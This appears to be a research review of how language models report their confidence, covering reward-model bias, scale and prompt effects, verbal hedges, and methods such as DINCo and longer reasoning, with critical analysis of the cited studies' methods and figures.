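In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that get high rewards. If people prefer confident answers, the reward model can learn to reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Leng, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). They first compared two models before and after preference training, using common-sense questions and a confidence scale from 0 to 10. After the training, both models used a narrower range of values, mostly near the top. One was trained with a reward model, and the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the compared answers without a separate reward model.

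Researchers gave reward models two copies of the same answer that differed only in the confidence score at the end, one between 7 and 10 and the other between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. Preference data rarely includes confidence scores, so this bias may come from a more general bias toward assured writing.

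The strongest evidence comes from changing the reward model. Leng and colleagues further trained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, then used it to train Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Both were better calibrated than models trained with the ordinary reward model on the same prompts. Llama's ECE on GSM8K was 6.4 percentage points lower than with standard training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

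The runs with the same prompts differed only in their reward model, so the reward does affect stated confidence. The experiment used small models from 2024, and it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from the reward. The models had already gone through instruction tuning before preference training, so the comparison misses anything that instruction tuning added.

### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

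Many reasoning models also learn by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. Such a reward does nothing to keep the model's probabilities calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes this argument by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers.

Suppose that label A is right 70% of the time for a certain kind of question and label B is right the other 30%, and the model gives A a probability of p. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −ln(probability of the right label), which here is

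−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

This is lowest at p = 0.7, the true frequency. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

This is highest at p = 1, so the model does best by always choosing A. Some training methods also penalise moving too far from the starting model, which can keep p below 1 but doesn't specifically move it towards 0.7.

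Xie and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-4B, a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Further supervised fine-tuning lowered the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. On the same training data, DPO and a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO made the confidence measure less reliable. The training data came from the same seven benchmarks as the tests, so the gains from fine-tuning might be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

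Xie and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of a label or of "Yes", so their experiment is causal evidence about token probabilities but not about written numbers. If the model is never asked to report its confidence during training, the reward doesn't act directly on the tokens "95" or "40". Training could still raise stated confidence indirectly, for example if the model bases its report on probabilities that training has made more extreme.

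### The chat format

When a chat model rates its confidence in an answer, that answer usually appears in the model's own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answers into the user's turn and asked for confidence again. On MMLU, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and verbal labels converted to numbers were 27 points higher.

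The effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3-30B but only 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. It was 11 points in GPT-5.2, and averaged 8 to 17 points for the six open models on three other sets of questions. The researchers call it an "ownership bias", and it is contrary to chat models' common tendency to agree with the user.

This is causal evidence that the framing of the conversation affects stated confidence. It doesn't fully isolate ownership, because the wording of the confidence question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer". The researchers also placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one after another, so the model wouldn't have chosen most of the answers it rated as its own.

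Models seem to give high numbers partly because an answer is presented as their own and partly because it is the answer they would have given. In Zhao and colleagues' replacement test, confidence was much lower for the new answers than for the model's original answer, even though the new answers were also in the assistant's turn. Where an answer appears therefore can't be the whole explanation for high confidence.

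## What changing the scale does

If models write 90 and 95 because those numbers are familiar, a scale without them should change their reports. If models instead prefer a place near the top of any scale, the numbers should change but their relative position should not. Dai and Wang tested this by repeating their experiment on 12 scales besides 0–100. On nearly all of them, the lowest value still meant no confidence and the highest certainty. To compare scales, Dai and Wang converted each report c on a scale from l to u into its relative position,

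(c − l) / (u − l),

so 15 on a scale of 0–20 and 90 on a scale of 60–100 both become 0.75.

### Measuring how informative the reports are

Their main measure is M-ratio, which they take from Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*. Psychologists use it in experiments where a person decides which of two things, A or B, they saw and then rates their confidence. The measure d′ shows how well the person tells A from B:

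d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who answers "B" on 84% of the B trials and 16% of the A trials has a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, who used all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need to produce the same ratings. M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, M-ratio is 0.75, so the ratings captured only part of the information available from the task. As *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains, a value above 1 means that the ratings used information beyond what drove the decision.

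The division matters because AUROC tends to rise with ability at the task. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), three models sorted sentences into two classes and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Across models and tasks, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. M-ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, even though Mistral Medium used essentially only two of the five values on one task. Reports that use few values can therefore still capture much of the available information.

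Dai and Wang's questions have four options or an open answer, so there is no two-way decision from which to calculate d′. They instead calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence reports, by comparing how many right and wrong answers lie above a cut-off. For meta-d′, the cut-off is a relative position of 0.9 or 0.95. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects that a ratio of this kind doesn't measure efficiency, because its numerator and denominator come from the same table of confidence and correctness. The ratio is therefore close to 1 by construction, and departures from 1 reflect the shape of the confidence distribution. Cacioli used M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper, and replacing it reversed the difference between models.

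Dai and Wang's figures don't quite fit their formula. Dividing meta-d′ by M-ratio gives GPT-5.2 a d′ between 1.94 and 2.02 on all 13 scales, but a d′ calculated from the reports should change when the reports do. This model's M-ratio therefore varies between scales almost entirely because its meta-d′ varies, and meta-d′ depends on how well one cut-off separates right answers from wrong ones.

An invented model that only ever writes 90, 95 or 100 shows why the cut-off matters.

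| Report | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Relative position on 0–100 | Relative position on 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 30% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| 90 | 20% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

On the 0–100 scale, 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones are above a cut-off of 0.9, so meta-d′ is z(0.8) − z(0.5) = 0.84. With a cut-off of 0.95, only reports of 100 are above it, and meta-d′ is 0.52. If the model wrote the same numbers on a scale of 60–100, only 100 would be above either cut-off. Meta-d′ at 0.9 would fall from 0.84 to 0.52, although the reports would be just as informative.

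M-ratio may also depend on the general level of confidence. In human data, a bias towards high confidence raises M-ratio somewhat, according to *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025).

### Coarser and finer scales

The table shows M-ratio on seven of the scales, averaged over the three question sets.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 3–38 |
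|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

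Every model did best on 0–20 and, among the five scales that start at zero, worst on 0–5. Llama-3-8B, an older small model that Dai and Wang tested only on those five scales, followed the same pattern. Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between those scales, so better answers on some scales don't explain the differences.

The gain from switching from a 0–100 scale to 0–20 was between 0.03 and 0.08, much smaller than the differences between models. Part of this gain could come from the cut-off. Above a relative position of 0.9, a 0–5 scale has only one value (5) and a 0–10 scale has only one (10), while a 0–20 scale has two (19 and 20). AUROC would be a fairer test because it needs no cut-off, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale.

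Calibration also improved, but the size of the improvement depends on how the answers are binned. With ten equal-width bins, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With bins that held equal numbers of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. Llama 4 Maverick's ECE similarly fell by 0.033 with equal-width bins but by only 0.003 with equal-count bins.

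The reports were more spread out on the shorter scale. GPT-5.2's entropy on MMLU rose from 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale to 2.85 bits on the 0–20 scale, equivalent to going from about three equally common values to about seven. This is surprising because the shorter scale has only about a fifth as many values.

Familiar numbers still had some influence. On the 0–100 scale, GPT-5.2 mostly wrote 90, 95 and 100. If it had kept the same relative positions on the 0–20 scale, it would have mostly written 18, 19 and 20, of which only 20 is a multiple of five. At most 41% of its 0–100 reports on MMLU could have been 100, because its most common value, 95, made up 41%. Yet 61% of its reports on the 0–20 scale were multiples of five.

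Dai and Wang then checked whether the 0–20 scale's advantage came from always taking the most probable token. They repeated the MMLU test at temperatures of 0.3 and 1 with GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Model | Scale | Entropy, temperature 0 | Entropy, temperature 1 | M-ratio, temperature 0 | M-ratio, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 1.48 | 1.72 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 2.85 | 3.10 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
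| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–100 | 1.95 | 2.24 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–20 | 3.02 | 3.35 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Changing the scale spread the confidence reports far more than raising the temperature did. The higher temperature also lowered M-ratio slightly, so spreading the reports out doesn't by itself make them more informative. The 0–20 scale's advantage was the same at all three temperatures, 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for Llama 4 Maverick. This exact agreement is a little suspicious, like the regularities in the paper's baseline figures.

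These results partly contradict the claim that graded scales fail. A scale of 0–20 seems to make the reports somewhat more informative, but there is little sign that it gets models to report intermediate confidence. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. GPT-5.2 got 85% of the MMLU questions right and had an ECE of about 0.05 on this scale, so its average confidence must have been between about 0.80 and 0.90, or 16 to 18 out of 20. A well-calibrated model would also average 17 on these questions, so harder questions, on which the right report is often near 10, would better test whether a model can use the middle of the scale.

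### Raised lower bounds

On a scale of 60–100, a model that is halfway between no confidence and certainty should write 80. To test whether models make this adjustment, Dai and Wang kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 and 60. Raising it to 20 made little difference. GPT-5.2's M-ratio was 0.92 on 0–100, 0.90 on 20–100, 0.81 on 40–100 and 0.69 on 60–100, and the other models also did much worse on 60–100.

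The cut-off probably exaggerates the fall in M-ratio on the 60–100 scale, as it did for the invented model, but it doesn't explain all of the fall. M-ratio had already fallen for every model on the 40–100 scale, where a report of 95 is still above a relative position of 0.9 and a report of 90 is still below it.

The spread of the reports also shrank. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports spanned 12.4 points on the 0–100 scale and 2.9 points on the 60–100 scale. The span would have stayed at 12.4 if the model had kept writing the same numbers, and would have fallen to 5.0 if it had kept the same relative positions. For Qwen3-30B, the span fell from 7.8 points to 1.2, when the same relative positions would have given 3.1. Both models bunched their reports more tightly than a preference for particular numbers or for a relative position can explain by itself. Cutting off the bottom of the scale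 is therefore a poor way to make them use the rest of it.

### Odd ranges and reversed scales

A range such as 3–38 excludes 90, 95 and 100. Only seven of its 36 whole numbers (19%) are multiples of five, yet those seven made up 58% of GPT-5.2's reports and 68% of Qwen3-30B's, with the other models in between. This is strong evidence that the models prefer round numbers even when the ones they usually report are unavailable.

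Some reports also fell outside the range. Dai and Wang counted a report as a violation if it missed the range by more than 5% of the range's width, so 40 was a violation but 39 wasn't. By this measure, 8.6% of GPT-5.2's reports and 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's were violations. Nearly four-fifths of Qwen3-30B's reports were still in or very near the range, so it usually adapted to the scale before choosing a round number.

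Three wider ranges, 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79, had milder effects. Between 68.5% and 82.6% of reports were multiples of five, and M-ratio was 0.06 to 0.10 lower than on the 0–100 scale. The three ranges gave nearly the same results, which suggests that having irregular limits mattered more than where those limits were.

Lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 reduced every model's M-ratio by 0.02. Dai and Wang take this as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor. If so, the change should have affected Gemini 3.1 Pro most, since it wrote 100 on 68% of questions, but its M-ratio fell by no more than those of the Llama models, which most often wrote 90.

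The best evidence against a simple preference for high numbers comes from reversing the scale. GPT-5.2 was tested on MMLU with the lowest number meaning certainty and the highest meaning no confidence. A model that wrote 95 out of habit would have reported almost no confidence in nearly every answer. GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell only from 0.94 to 0.91 on the 0–100 scale and from 0.97 to 0.94 on the 0–20 scale, so the model must have mostly adjusted its numbers to their new meaning. Dai and Wang tested only this model on the reversed scale, and they don't give the distribution of its reports, which would show whether they clustered on 5 and 10 as the usual ones do on 95 and 90.

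The experiments suggest that models tend to report values near the confident end of a scale and, within that range, round numbers. Changing the scale weakens the tendency toward round numbers more than the tendency toward high confidence.

### Words as a scale

When a model states its confidence in words, it has no round numbers to choose from. A scale of ten named classes is fine enough for most purposes. If each class covers a tenth of the range and a reader takes its midpoint, an otherwise accurate report is off by at most 0.05, which adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. With only "low", "medium" and "high", each covering a third of the range, the error can reach 0.17 and the increase in the score 0.028. Even that is small compared with the 0.12 that a model adds by always choosing the top of the ten classes, read as 0.95, when it is right 60% of the time.

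In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 with ten named classes, compared with 0.17 and 0.68 when it wrote a single digit from 0 to 9. The digit prompt was also much shorter, so the small difference may not be due to the words. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, ECE was also lower for words than for percentages, but still high. Named classes may help a little, but they don't eliminate overconfidence.

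When models choose their own hedges, the words have no fixed values, so a reader has to learn what each one means. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is possible, using seven models and seven question sets. It defined a phrase's confidence as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and got 20 of them right, so the phrase meant about 65% for that model and question set.

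These values worked fairly well on new questions from the same set, with an average ECE of 0.08. On other question sets, the average was 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 for numbers the models stated directly. The comparison within a set gives the phrases an advantage, because Liu and colleagues estimated the phrases' values from labelled answers but used the stated numbers without adjustment.

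The order of the phrases wasn't stable either. The rank correlation between question sets averaged 0.21, so a phrase that marked a model's more accurate answers on one set could mark its less accurate ones on another. Small samples could cause some of this, since the value for "fairly certain" has a standard error of about nine percentage points. But the average correlation was still 0.21 when the researchers counted only phrases with at least 100 uses. Stronger models were more consistent.

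The internal confidence behind a phrase, like its accuracy, shifts between datasets. When Liu and Cohan scored hedges by internal confidence, the scores transferred less well to other datasets. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 within a dataset to 0.26 across datasets, and it rose in all 13 models.

A likely reason is that models don't change their wording enough when questions get harder. If a model wrote "probably" in every answer, its "probably" answers would be right exactly as often as its answers overall on that question set. In Liu and colleagues' results, the accuracy of answers using a given phrase tended to follow the model's overall accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.76. Numerical confidence has the same problem. When GPT-5.2 reported 95 in Dai and Wang's baseline test, it was right 89% of the time on MMLU but only 81% on TruthfulQA.

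## What changing the prompt does

A new scale changes only the values a model can report. Researchers have also changed the wording of the request, what the model has to rate, and how much it writes before giving a number. Any of these changes could raise or lower the average reported confidence, spread the reports out, or make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but one effect can occur without the others.

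Two early papers disagreed about how well asking a model for its confidence works. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues also noticed that a model could give one answer with 100% confidence and then, on a second attempt, a different answer with 95%. Both papers tested models that are now long out of date, but this inconsistency became the basis of a later method.

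### Tone and roles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical. Within a task, the average correlation between a model's rating and the probability the model gave the answer it chose was only 0.135.

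The researchers also tested how adding a sentence to the prompt affected three of the models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some sentences criticised the model's earlier answers, some praised them, and some were irrelevant, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster. Another told the model to make its report reflect the probabilities from its final layer.

| Added text | Average report (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
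|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Request to reflect token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

The first three additions significantly raised the average and lowered the correlation. The request to reflect token probabilities had no significant effect on either. A model's input includes the sampled tokens but not its token probabilities, so it may have no direct way to follow that request.

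Praise raised average confidence about 0.15 points more than an irrelevant sentence did, and criticism raised it 0.04 points less, so much of the increase that Zhang and colleagues attribute to tone seems to come from adding any text at all. The models also seem to be base models, judging by the paper's naming, and might react differently to praise or blame than chat models do. The lower correlations are hard to interpret because the added text came before the answer and could have changed the token probabilities as well as the reported confidence.

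Telling a model to be well calibrated may not help much either. Dai and Wang asked GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster on MMLU, and its M-ratio hardly changed on either the 0–100 or the 0–20 scale. They tested only one model on one set of questions, but their experiment shows more directly than the correlations with token probability whether wording makes reports more informative.

Other roles do change the average. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o reported higher confidence when they played an expert than when they played a layman, although their accuracy was similar. Confidence was also higher for an Asian persona than for personas of other races, and lower for a woman than for other genders. A persona gives the model no information about whether a particular answer is right, so these shifts can only make the reported confidence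 less accurate or correct an existing bias by luck.

### Example scores

Base models need a few worked examples to show them the format of a reply, and each example includes a confidence score. Zhang and colleagues tried many pairs of example scores with three models on three tasks. When both examples had the same score, the models' reported scores varied less. Very high example scores pushed most reports to between 8 and 10. Example scores that were close but not identical, such as 5 and 6, gave the best combination of accuracy and correlation with token probability.

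Well-chosen examples can keep the reports from all being the same value. They can do this without giving the model any information about its own knowledge, since the scores in the examples can influence the reports directly. Their advantage may be smaller on new tasks, because the three tasks used to select them were among the eight in the main evaluation.

Across 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, more varied confidence reports tended to correlate more strongly with token probability, but also to be further from it in value. The stronger correlation is partly arithmetic, because a model that always reports 9 can't show any correlation. Varied reports can carry information about the answer, but they can also vary for unrelated reasons.

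### Asking for confidence without an answer

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* also tested whether models report confidence more accurately when they don't have to answer at the same time. In its method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, then answers them in response to a separate prompt. The closest comparison is a quiz prompt, in which the model answers the ten questions and estimates its score in the same reply.

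The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The table gives the average ECE, in percentage points, over the nine combinations of subject and level. These averages are calculated from the paper's results for each combination, because its published averages for Claude and GPT-4o are swapped.

| Model | Answer and confidence for each question | Quiz | AFCE |
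|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The swap also affects a headline result. The paper reports that AFCE reduced GPT-4o's average ECE by 58.4% compared with the ordinary prompt, but that is the reduction for Claude. GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.

AFCE helped most on expert questions, where the models had been very overconfident. On easy questions, it often made calibration worse. Llama got 90% of the college biology questions right under both the ordinary prompt and AFCE, but its ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points. The model must have underestimated its score on at least some sets of questions, because even predicting ten out of ten every time would have produced an error of only ten points.

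Much of the improvement could therefore come from lower confidence estimates on every question. If Llama had predicted six out of ten every time, its average ECE would have been 14.9 points, almost the same as with AFCE. That constant is chosen with hindsight, but it shows that Llama could have achieved almost the same result without distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. GPT-4o is better evidence for the method, because its estimates followed difficulty more closely under AFCE than under the other prompts.

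The researchers suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging confidence, so the model falls back on a typical high number. Another possible explanation is that models rate their own answers too highly, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, and with AFCE there is no answer in the conversation to rate. AFCE gives one estimate for ten questions, so a user can't tell which of the ten answers to doubt. Asking before the model answers also loses some information, since Kumaran's probes detected much more about correctness after the model had answered than before.

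### Rating the alternatives

A model that gives 100% to one answer and 95% to an incompatible one must be wrong about at least one of them. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses this kind of inconsistency to correct the model's stated confidence. The paper proposes that models are suggestible, meaning that when a model knows little about a topic, seeing a claim in the prompt makes it more confident in that claim. For example, a model might report 60% confidence that a little-known actor was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% confidence that the same actor was born in 1990.

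Their method, DINCo, has the model generate alternatives to its answer and rate each one in a separate prompt. It assumes that suggestibility multiplies the model's underlying confidence by the same factor β for every answer to a question. If the answers are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, the underlying confidences add up to 1, so β is the sum of the reported ones. The corrected confidence in an answer c is

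f(c) / max(1, Σ f(c′)),

where f is the reported confidence and the sum includes the original answer and the alternatives. If two birth years each get 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and each corrected value is 0.5. With five years at 0.6, each falls to 0.2. For a familiar fact, the model might give its answer 0.95 and two alternatives 0.02 each. The sum is then 0.99, and the confidence stays at 0.95.

The ratings have to come from separate prompts. If the model rates all the alternatives together, it can make the numbers add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency. A second model also checks whether the alternatives contradict the answer and whether any of them repeat each other. Without this check, the correction made Qwen3-8B's calibration on trivia questions worse than no correction, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.358 instead of 0.240.

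Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested for suggestibility by adding up Qwen3-8B's confidence in the alternative answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The total was higher on average when the model's answer was wrong, although many wrong answers had totals near zero. This is good evidence that the model's confidence is inconsistent, but weaker evidence that seeing a claim causes the high confidence, because the model saw every claim it rated. A general tendency to say yes to unfamiliar claims could produce the same totals.

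Kim and Kang provide some independent support. They inserted answers into the model's reply and had the model write only its confidence, which barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones. But models also tended to favour their own wrong answers. Suggestibility alone doesn't explain this, since every answer was equally visible.

DINCo itself averages the corrected confidence with agreement over repeated samples. The next table shows results averaged over four small open models on TriviaQA. Every method except plain P(True) could call the model up to ten times.

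| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.279 | 0.283 | 0.766 |
| Agreement over samples | 0.209 | 0.239 | 0.772 |
| P(True), corrected with alternatives | 0.160 | 0.196 | 0.824 |
| DINCo | 0.110 | 0.168 | 0.849 |

The higher AUROC means that DINCo's ratings of the alternatives added information about which answers were right, as well as lowering the average confidence. Extra samples didn't replace that information. With Qwen3-8B, DINCo with ten calls did better than agreement over 100 samples. DINCo also nearly eliminated ties, giving different confidence values to 99.8% of pairs of answers, compared with 67% for P(True).

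These results use the probability of a "Yes" token instead of a number the model writes. Wang and Stengel-Eskin report that the method also helps with written numbers, but on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, a text-only version brought confidence closer to accuracy than agreement alone did and was worse at identifying errors. For GPT-4.1, it lowered ECE to 0.161, compared with 0.220 for agreement alone, but AUROC was 0.605, compared with 0.750. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with AUROC falling from 0.748 to 0.697.

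### Longer reasoning

A model can also explore alternatives by reasoning before it answers. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this on 270 questions with a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They controlled how long the model reasoned. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the limit, they cut it off and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%.

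The reports were compared with semantic entropy, which was calculated from ten short answers without reasoning. The two methods generated similar amounts of text when the reasoning was about 200 tokens long.

| Questions | Method | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, about 200 tokens | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
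| Factual | Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Maths | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Maths | Stated confidence, about 200 tokens | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Maths | Semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

The factual questions are the better test because reasoning hardly changed the model's accuracy on them. Its confidence reports still became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On maths questions, reasoning also led the model to get far more answers right, so the two rows compare confidence in different sets of answers.

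Across all questions, AUROC rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.80 with up to 500 tokens of reasoning. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. Reasoning therefore helped the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the model still made little use of the lower half of the scale and was very overconfident when wrong.

Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers considered in it and predicted DeepSeek's final answer. They measured how evenly GPT-4o-mini spread its probability over the listed answers. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own reports. Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no direct access to its uncertainty and has to summarise the alternatives it has written down.

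The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the written reasoning contains enough information to estimate confidence about as well as DeepSeek does. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. The prompt also told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and in one published example it wrote that its confidence was high. GPT-4o-mini may have used such remarks as well as the alternatives.

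The experiment didn't examine DeepSeek's activations or token probabilities, so it can't rule out that they contain information about uncertainty. Kumaran and colleagues found such information in Gemma 3 27B right after a short answer. DeepSeek could have similar information but report it poorly when it has to answer immediately. Answering immediately is also unusual for a model trained to reason first.

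Reasoning doesn't reliably fix stated confidence in other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still overconfident in Michael and colleagues' trivia test, and reasoning barely reduced clustering in Merdjanovska and colleagues' classification tests. How much it helps may depend on whether the reasoning covers other answers or only supports the first one.

Sampling and stated confidence can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answer each question 16 times. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 78.3% when each vote was weighted by the model's reported confidence from 0 to 10. The weighting may have helped, but the majority vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the difference in prompts could also have changed the answers.

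### How the protocol changes the comparison

Claims that one confidence measure beats another can depend on a prompt that researchers hardly notice. Kim and Kang tested this on 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they calculated its token probability. The average AUROC of stated confidence therefore stayed at 0.702.

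| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|
| Question followed by "Answer:" | 0.568 |
| Question alone, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.549 |
| Question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 |
| Question with an instruction to give a guess and its probability | 0.757 |

Stated confidence looks much better than token probability with the bare question, but worse with the prompt that produced the answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the ranking of the two measures reversed clearly enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

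Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess, probably because a chat model usually answers a bare question in a full sentence. If it would normally begin "The capital was", "Luoyang" is an unlikely first word even when the model is sure of the city. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the confidence prompt. But a higher average can't by itself raise AUROC, so the instruction must also have removed differences in probability that had little to do with whether the answers were right.

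Which prompt gave the lower expected calibration error (ECE) depended on how hard the questions were. Token probability was underconfident after the bare question in most combinations, and overconfident after the confidence prompt in all of them. The confidence prompt therefore usually gave better calibration where models got more than half the questions right, but never did so where they got fewer than half right.

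Xia and colleagues address another weakness of the usual comparisons, which don't check how confidence responds to language. Their framework has three measures. Robustness is high if confidence stays the same when the instructions change but the answer doesn't. Stability is high if differently worded answers with the same meaning get the same confidence. Sensitivity is high if answers with different meanings get different confidence.

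Confidence that stays steady under rewording is not necessarily good, because the model may write the same number whatever the answer is. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, the predictor that used only the question's difficulty had a perfect stability of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 0.00. A model that wrote 95 every time would get the same two scores. When the researchers tested ten confidence measures on 11 models, most of the measures were robust and stable but did poorly on sensitivity.

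### Whether new evidence matters more than wording

The results mostly fit a simple pattern. Tone and personas moved the average confidence, example scores changed the spread, and AFCE lowered reported confidence without identifying which answers were wrong. The clear gains in discrimination came when the model gave itself more to judge by, either by rating other answers or by reasoning at length. These methods make more of the model's knowledge available, but they can't add facts the model doesn't have, and they take many times more compute than asking for a number.

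Kim and Kang's results are an exception, because a short instruction greatly improved how well token probability ranked the same answers. Changing the wording can evidently reveal information that a poor measurement missed. The same could be true of written numbers, but the studies of tone and personas didn't test this properly. Zhang and colleagues compared the numbers with token probability instead of correctness, and the persona study mainly compared averages.

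The case for new evidence also lacks an important control. Podolak and Verma compared long reasoning with almost none, so the improvement could come from the alternatives in the text, the repeated instruction to reconsider confidence, or the extra computation alone. Having the model write a passage of the same length that mentions no other answers would help separate these explanations.

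## Whether stated confidence behaves like an attractor

Rewording a prompt can change the confidence a model reports, but that doesn't show whether the reports would later return to their usual value. Testing this requires a sequence of reports, such as the ratings a model gives when asked repeatedly. Researchers have developed such tests for whole conversations and for chains of revised answers, but have rarely applied them to confidence.

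### How researchers test for attractors

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, studied models that repeatedly revise their answers to hard problems. They call a set of answers A an attractor if it meets three conditions:

- From any answer in A, the chance that the next answer falls outside A is below a small bound, ε₀.
- From any answer in a larger set around A, called its basin, the chain reaches A after some number of steps with a probability above 1 − ε₁.
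- No smaller part of A is itself an attractor.

By this definition, 53.8% of chains entered an attractor within their first four rounds, averaged over 27 combinations of method, model and problem set.

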